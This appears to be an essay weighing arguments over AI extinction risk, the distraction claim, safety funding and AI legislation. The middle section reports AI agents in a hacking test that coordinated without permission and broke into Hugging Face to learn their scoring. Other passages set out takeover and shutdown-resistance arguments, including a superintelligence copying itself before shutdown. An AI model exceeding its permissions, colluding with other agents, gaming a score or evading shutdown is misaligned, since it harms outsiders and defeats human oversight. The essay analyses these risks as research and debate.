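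The argument also has a mathematical version. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown closes every option. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of nine other states. If someone ranks these ten outcomes at random, shutdown will come top only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could.

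Thorstad answers by imagining "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If designers replaced the shutdown state with 91 of these states, the same counting method would predict that the agent goes to Dreamland 91% of the time. Either this trick solves the shutdown problem, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

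Thorstad also points out that training doesn't assign goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. This is his best objection, because no one can use the theorem to predict how an agent will behave without also knowing what its training taught it to value. He shows that his opponents haven't established that training will fail so badly, but he doesn't show that it will teach good values.

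Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad attacks, the claim that power is useful for most goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. He proves that, on several versions of this measure, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power.

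But many options can't be ranked this way, because which one offers more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. If the agent goes left, it can rule out any one of them, and the other nine become equally likely. If it goes right, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will go left, while an agent that wants only one outcome will go right, because that gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

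Absolute power is different, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty will never do better with less power. Tarsney concludes that most agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would have reason to seek it, unless the attempt required great sacrifices or they already expected to get most of what they wanted. The usefulness of power predicts much less about agents' behavior in a world of many strong rivals, where none can hope to control everything.

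Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the full argument for catastrophe, because aligning AI agents may not be very hard. He also says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. So the disagreement depends largely on two questions of fact: how well training controls what agents value, and whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

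### What happened in 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like tasks in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the foundation reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 30%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported scores of 62.7% under the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% under one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

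The gap between those two scores supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' doubt that such tests are worth the score-chasing they encourage. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. But even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best score from six months earlier.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

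Both results are strong evidence against the prediction that general-purpose models would stall soon after they learned to write fluent text. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is that people are slow to put new abilities to use. Neither test measures what a model would do with power over people.

The best evidence about that comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

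This weakens the evidence Thorstad took from GPT-4o. A model can explain why breaking into a company is wrong and still take part in a break-in when working as an agent. The incident also shows that many agents can coordinate without permission, and that an agent may harm outsiders to do better on an assignment.

The agents sought information about a score, and people contained them. That isn't evidence that they wanted power for its own sake or would have accepted mass deaths to get what they wanted. A burglar who breaks into an office to read an exam paper shows contempt for the rules, but that doesn't make him likely to commit murder. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people know a lot about how burglars differ from murderers but very little about how an agent's willingness to break rules changes as it becomes more capable.

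### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

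Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about a superintelligence emerging after AI systems had begun to improve themselves.

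Coxon made the same distinction. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction at present because current models can't outsmart people to that degree, International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and thought it had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. Neither man claimed that the incidents so far had come close to killing everyone. Their forecast depends on how quickly AI improves itself and whether alignment research keeps up.

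Other experts supported them. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023, told the BBC that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable". Dame Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the posts but suspected that some of the messaging might be marketing, since both companies were preparing to go public.

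These people know far more than outsiders about what the models can do and what the laboratories have failed to solve. Hubinger's statement that his company has no plan is especially good evidence, because it is about work he leads and it embarrasses his employer. His 10% estimate is weaker evidence, because building AI doesn't give someone a record of successful forecasts about extinction, and people who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

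An essay in Prospect makes a similar complaint about expertise. It objects to the framing of Coxon's and Hubinger's claims rather than to their numbers, and argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. The linguist Emily Bender tells the magazine that society needs many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. The essay calls AGI "scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence and says that AI's real successes have come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

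The essay is right that someone can understand a model well and still know little about how governments or economies will respond to it. But it doesn't answer the question of whether 10% is too high. The claim about narrow systems also looks dated now that a general-purpose model has got so far on ARC-AGI-3. Prospect acknowledges that malicious users could already do serious damage with AI, including by getting help to build biological weapons, though it says that would be hard in practice.

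Mark O'Connell, who wrote a book about transhumanists, said in The Irish Times that he had not believed in an AI apocalypse ten years earlier and still didn't. (He attributes the 10% estimate to Coxon, but it was Hubinger's.) He thinks talk of an apocalypse helps the industry raise money. He also reads the paperclip story as a metaphor for capitalism, because a company that pursues market dominance regardless of the harm to people already behaves like the machine in the story. The metaphor is a good one, but the story could also be an accurate warning about AI.

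Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had earlier accused much of the left of dismissing AI too quickly. It quotes several left-wing magazines that describe language models as merely predicting the next word, and the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls them "spicy autocomplete". The article replies that something can be simple to describe and still have large effects. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which climate change deniers used to cite as proof that it couldn't matter. A model that learns to predict words across a huge range of subjects may have to represent a good deal about the world, and developers now also train models to solve problems step by step.

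The comparison works against critics who argue that AI can't do much because it predicts words, but Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor don't rest their arguments on that. It also goes too far if it suggests that doubting the risk of extinction from AI is like denying climate change. Climate scientists have a well-tested theory and over a century of measurements, while AI researchers disagree widely and have no past case to study.

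### Could people stop it in time?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) try to put three objections that circulate mostly in the press into proper logical form. One, the distraction claim, is more about attention and politics than the danger itself. The other two concern what people could do to prevent a disaster. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so the authors aren't neutral, but readers can check their reasoning.

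Some critics say that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings, such as carelessness, malice or weak regulation. They argue that society already has good reasons to correct those failings, so it needn't spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study such takeovers to learn which failings matter most. If critics insisted that every possible disaster involves some human failing, their advice to reduce human failings would be too vague to act on.

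Other critics expect humanity to have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. In the magazine Noema, Blake Richards and colleagues pointed out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, which is a long way off. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a hostile AI and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

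Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could persuade people to help it, break into other computers and copy itself before anyone switched it off, so the best time to stop is before anyone builds one. That requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and rival companies to hold back together, and the authors doubt either will happen.

Part of this answer follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a machine far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion, can outwit them. But it doesn't follow from the definition that such a machine will arrive before people have learned from weaker ones. If progress is gradual, there may be more accidents like the one at Hugging Face, and each will give people a chance to correct something.

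That accident is also a partial answer to Schmidt. People did notice the attack, but only after it had ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The week's delay was tolerable because the agents' target was a scoring system.

### Counting only people alive today

If AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is 820 million, not counting anyone yet to be born. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save 8.2 million of those lives in expectation. Saving that many with malaria nets, at $4,000 per life, would cost about $33 billion.

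Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this kind of argument to governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They argue that governments should do much more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI "even if future generations do not matter at all". Both have ties to longtermism. When they wrote the chapter, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley worked at the Global Priorities Institute.

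They start with Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one such disaster in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and the world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

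Governments already compare the cost of safety measures with the deaths they prevent. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Suppose a ten-year programme against all three dangers costs the United States $400 billion. At $10 million per life, its benefits would match its cost if it prevented 40,000 American deaths in expectation. That would only require lowering the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe from 1.85% to about 1.83%.

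The weakest part of this calculation is Ord's 10% for AI, which accounts for more than half of the total risk. That figure includes AI takeovers that leave most people alive, which would fall short of five billion deaths. Shulman and Thornley also cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, but they warn that small changes in wording changed the answers to an earlier survey by an implausibly large amount.

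Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future people out. If governments treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, they might demand extreme sacrifices from living people to reduce existential risk very slightly, and most voters would never accept that. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. A longtermist can reply that a good moral theory also limits what people must sacrifice. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, though, that limit wouldn't tell a treasury when to stop spending.

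Longtermism would still have a smaller role in making the case for refuges that could help civilisation recover from a disaster. Such refuges would do little for most people alive today, so they might fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists persuade voters to pay for the refuges voluntarily, as a gift to the future.

The argument from living people fails if the risk is low enough, and how low depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion spent on AI safety would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. The same amount spent on malaria nets saves 250,000 lives. If only today's 8.2 billion people count, the two uses of the money save the same expected number of lives when the risk of extinction is about 0.3%, because 1% of 0.3% of 8.2 billion is roughly 250,000. The table repeats the calculation for less effective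 spending. The last column uses a much easier test, in which the United States government counts only its 340 million residents and values each life at $10 million.

| Share of AI catastrophes that $1 billion prevents | Risk needed to match malaria nets | Risk needed to pass the government's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | Never matches | 3% |

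At Hubinger's 10% risk, spending a billion dollars on AI safety does more good than spending it on malaria nets if it prevents more than about 0.03% of catastrophes. At Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low 0.1% risk, it does less good than nets even if it prevents 1% of catastrophes. At that risk, the case for AI safety over nets depends on counting future people. Counting 10^14 of them lowers the 0.3% threshold in the top row to 0.000025%.

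Two adjustments make the test harder to pass. Malaria nets mostly save young children, who may gain 60 years of life, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If we count years of life instead of deaths, the risks in the middle column rise by about half. People alive today also lose nothing from an extinction that happens after they have died, so only the risk in the next few decades should count fully. A 10% risk spread over a century is a much smaller threat to them than Hubinger's 10% within ten years.

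The share of catastrophes that money can prevent is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. Hubinger's two claims have opposite implications for the value of funding safety research. A risk above 10% makes the research more valuable, but if nobody has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, another billion dollars might achieve very little. It might also achieve a great deal, because the most useful discoveries may not have been made yet.

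So a person can worry about AI, and want governments to spend far more on preventing a disaster, without being a longtermist. A long pause is harder to justify if AGI would end disease and ageing, because people would die waiting for it. Someone who counts only living people has much less to lose by waiting if they doubt that AGI would bring such benefits. If they expect those benefits, they might accept Hubinger's 10%, pay for the safety research and still want AGI within a few years.

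## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Since 2023, critics of longtermism have argued that talk of AI-caused extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from the harms AI already causes. For example, an official who spends the week on superintelligence can't spend it on software that rejects job applicants because of their race. This distraction claim is about the effects of such talk, so whether it is true doesn't depend on whether the danger of extinction is real.

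### The letters of 2023 and the replies

The pause letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Emily Bender and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter. They wrote in a statement that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They named three harms that the letter left out: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread prejudice and misinformation, and a few people are gaining too much power. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

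The two sides were closer on policy than this suggests. The *Stochastic Parrots* team supported the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make decisions about AI development. But they wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. A six-month pause would do little for workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering violent text.

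In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement on extinction (Goudarzi, 2023). It mentioned no present harm from AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, published the same month, argued that focusing on imagined risks does a disservice to people and the planet. One of its examples was the 360,000 gallons of cooling water that a medium-sized data centre may use each day.

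*Nature* followed in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether extinction talk causes these things. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They also note that OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator in 2024 that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety. They take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less talk of every kind of harm. A critic could reply that a company can warn the public about distant dangers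 while silencing its staff about nearer ones.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes a different objection to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers there put the real risk at about one in 100. *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit of one in ten million, roughly the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. He thinks *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with that much confidence.

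Price gives a good reason not to drop the subject, but his principle doesn't settle how to divide time between a possible catastrophe and harms that are certain. He accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that one community work on both kinds of risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise wrote in TIME that such risks were no reason to stop talking about present harms.

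Whether the two subjects compete is a question of fact. Talk of extinction could have any of five effects:

1. People who hear it worry less about present harms.
2. Newspapers give present harms less space.
3. Researchers do less work on them.
4. Funders spend less on them.
5. Governments pass fewer or weaker laws against them.

If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, people give those harms less attention than they would have without it. This effect is hard to establish, because ChatGPT made people more interested in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

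### What readers worry about

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with opening lines, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style the same across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

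Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

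| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
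| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the first result is clearly significant, and it counts against the distraction claim. The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is consistent with distraction and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold. But it didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one of each kind. The unadjusted p-values from Study 3 imply that a drop of more than about 0.2 points in likelihood or impact is improbable, so any distraction caused by five headlines is probably small.

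In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further and took the study to show that it "simply is not true" that such discussion draws attention away from present harms.

That conclusion is too strong even for individuals. People can rate every danger a nine, but they have to ration their reading time, donations and votes. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the outcomes and offered them a petition to sign, which comes closer to rationing, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on ratings. The control group read no headlines, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about bias.

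The experiments also can't measure how institutions behave. A minister has limited time and money and faces pressure from lobbyists, so she could remain as worried about biased software as before and still put off the bill that would address it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't picture themselves being affected. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that public concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a reason to talk more about present harms.

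### What newspapers print

News stories can crowd one another out. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or another big news event. Journalists had less room to cover these disasters, even though the victims needed help just as badly.

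AI coverage may not work the same way, since extinction stories might take space from sport or celebrity news rather than from stories about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes. But a study of published headlines can't show which stories editors would otherwise have run.

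Some coverage of the extinction debate brought attention to its critics. Reuters mentioned them in its headline about the pause letter. A July 2023 Washington Post article described how elite universities had become fixated on an AI apocalypse and quoted people who compared the idea to a religion. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. This evidence makes a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, since the AI boom might have increased those searches even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

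### Who researchers work with

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, by 20,690 authors. Classified by keyword, 2,874 of these were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 covered both.

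They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined two people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. With camps of this size, only about half of the links would join people in the same camp if they chose co-authors without regard to camp.

The divide is real, but the headline figure may exaggerate it. The three percentages are consistent only if every link falls within safety, within ethics or between the two. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had used both sets of keywords, so the calculation must either exclude them or assign them to one side. Many of the most active researchers seem to have at least some interest in both subjects.

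Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two camps, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from some researchers having far more co-authors than others. Their test of distance is more convincing. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

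None of this measures whether research on extinction displaces research on bias. Astronomers and botanists also rarely write papers together, yet the growth of one field doesn't shrink the other. To show displacement, someone would have to find researchers who moved from bias to extinction, or departments that hired for one instead of the other. Roytburg and Miller treat the distraction argument as one of the tensions behind the split and don't try to settle it.

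Counting safety papers wouldn't settle the question either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that writers often define AI safety by its concern with catastrophe. Yet very few of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* were mainly about catastrophe. If safety research has displaced ethics research at conferences, most of that safety research was on topics such as jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

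### Where the money goes

The critics' own organisations kept their funding after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to fight bias in AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms.

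Funding for safety grew too. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, more than it spent on all AI risk work in 2020. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they can't show which side has more money.

They do make it hard to believe that talk of extinction made funding for ethics work suddenly collapse. But they are weak evidence about displacement, because Ford was never likely to fund research on superintelligence, nor Open Philanthropy to fund DAIR. Displacement is more likely where one budget covers both kinds of work, as in a national research council or a technology company. But companies have cut both kinds. Microsoft laid off an AI ethics team in March 2023, and OpenAI broke up its team for controlling superintelligence in May 2024. Both teams may have lost out to product development.

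### What governments take up

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers document and the risks governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and sorted the risks and harms to individuals, societies and the living world into 14 categories. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. They argue that the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative catastrophes instead.

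They coded the research papers but did not code the summit's documents in the same way, so they measured only one side of this gap. They had also chosen the papers for discussing risks and harms. Still, their review shows that researchers were producing plenty of work on present harms in 2023, which is evidence that talk of extinction had not displaced such research by then.

The summit's agenda supports the critics better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national bodies were best placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find the focus unsurprising, because climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That division is reasonable if the other bodies are strong enough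 to act, but present harms are still at a disadvantage if those bodies have less money and less access to heads of government.

The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The same article criticizes both sides of the debate for neglecting the global South, where misinformation was already causing harm in countries such as Kenya before language models arrived.

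Swoboda and colleagues also point out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. If fear of extinction dominated AI policy, one might have expected him to do the opposite. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which was a setback for efforts to address both present harms and extinction risk.

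Legislators have since acted on both kinds of risk.

| | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in 2025 and 2026 | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315 | The US Take It Down Act; California's ban on AI-only firing decisions; EU bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| Vetoed or delayed since 2024 | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 7 on automated decisions at work (vetoed); Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (delayed); EU duties for high-risk AI (delayed) |

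SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

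The delay in Europe is the best evidence in the table for the distraction claim. The EU's high-risk duties cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, where much of the harm from discrimination occurs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but they have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Meanwhile, the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which include duties on large-scale risks, began to apply in August 2025.

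But the delay has other likely causes. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The high-risk duties also affect thousands of businesses, many of which wanted more time, while the rules for the most powerful models affect only a handful. Legislators could have made the same choices without any influence from longtermism.

The comparison refutes the claim that legislators have stopped acting on present harms, but it can't show how many laws they would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction. Counting laws also treats a reporting duty for a few companies as equal to a ban that protects millions of people, and it ignores enforcement. A ban on firing decisions made solely by AI does little for workers if inspectors don't have time to take up their complaints.

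### How to test for displacement in institutions

Suppose two parliamentary committees each held 10 hearings a year on present harms from AI. After a widely reported warning about extinction, the first committee takes up the subject and the second doesn't. The next year, the first holds 12 hearings on present harms and the second holds 16. If the two were otherwise alike, the first committee held four fewer hearings on present harms than it would have without the warning. Someone who looked only at that committee would see an increase from 10 to 12 and conclude that talk of extinction had not drawn attention away from present harms.

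A real study would need many such institutions, and committees that take up extinction probably differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers could avoid this problem with Eisensee and Strömberg's method. A warning about extinction gets much more coverage on a quiet news day than during an election or a war. Since that timing is mostly luck, researchers could compare what legislatures, regulators and newspapers did about present harms in the months after warnings that got heavy coverage and warnings that got little.

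An experiment would be better still. Researchers could randomly assign the offices of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States to receive a briefing on extinction, one on present harms, both or neither. Over the next year, they could record the bills each legislator sponsors, the questions each asks in hearings and the money each proposes for enforcement. They would have to decide in advance how to classify subjects that fit both categories, such as cyberattacks, and the counters shouldn't know which briefing each office had received. A similar experiment could give grant panels a fixed budget to divide, so that more money for one subject meant less for something else.

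The researchers should also record what each office or panel gave up to make time for extinction. If legislators held fewer hearings on an unrelated subject, such as road signs, the time did not come from present harms. If offices that received only the extinction briefing did less about present harms than offices that received no briefing, that would be evidence for the critics' claim.

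## What drives the race to AGI: belief, money or rivalry?

Gebru and Torres say an ideology drives the race to build AGI. Other critics think companies promise AGI because the promise attracts investors. The companies often say they can't slow down while their competitors keep going. A founder can have all three motives, believing in a coming utopia, making money by describing it and fearing that someone worse will build AGI first. But the explanations lead to different predictions about who will join the race and what would slow it.

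| | Belief | Money | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies build AGI | Founders think it will transform or save humanity | Promises of it bring in investment, and products bring in revenue | Each company or country fears what happens if another gets there first |
| Who should join | People with transhumanist or longtermist ideas, even if there is no profit in it | Anyone who can raise the capital | Anyone whose position a rival's AGI would threaten |
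| What should slow it | Believers change their minds or lose influence | Investors stop expecting a return | Competitors slow down together and can check on one another |

### The people who started the laboratories

Belief is the best explanation of how the race began. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025) adds that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*.

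Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, Religion News Service reports. Altman wrote this in a February 2023 post, where he also credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. By then Yudkowsky was warning that AGI would kill everyone, so Altman may have been teasing him. But the claim fits Hagey's account, and Altman had little to gain by inventing it.

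The founders also started before AGI was respectable. Altman recalls that in 2014, while he was trying to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever, people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on AGI. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in Fortune (2025). Founders like to remember themselves as outcasts, and Altman leaves out that Google had bought DeepMind that January for a reported £400 million. Investors could already see that an AGI laboratory might make them rich, even if most scientists thought the goal was foolish.

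None of this shows that anyone founded a company because of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future. Hagey traces Altman's interest in ambitious technology partly to Thiel's complaint that progress had stagnated. That complaint is about the present economy, and a person can want AGI because of it without having any view about the distant future.

Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. Many of its founders and some of its early backers had links to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". That fairly describes its origins, but Google and Amazon, which have no history in the movement, later became major investors.

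### Fellowships in Washington

Effective altruist donors have also tried to influence government. In a call for applicants, Open Philanthropy offered to train people in technology policy and pay for them to work full-time in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. The placements, which focused on AI and biotechnology, were to begin in 2022 and last six or twelve months. Applicants didn't need policy experience.

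Open Philanthropy was the initial funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows in government for one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense and think tanks such as RAND among the hosts. Horizon says it wants to supply public servants who understand new technology. Lawmakers need such people because they have struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy.

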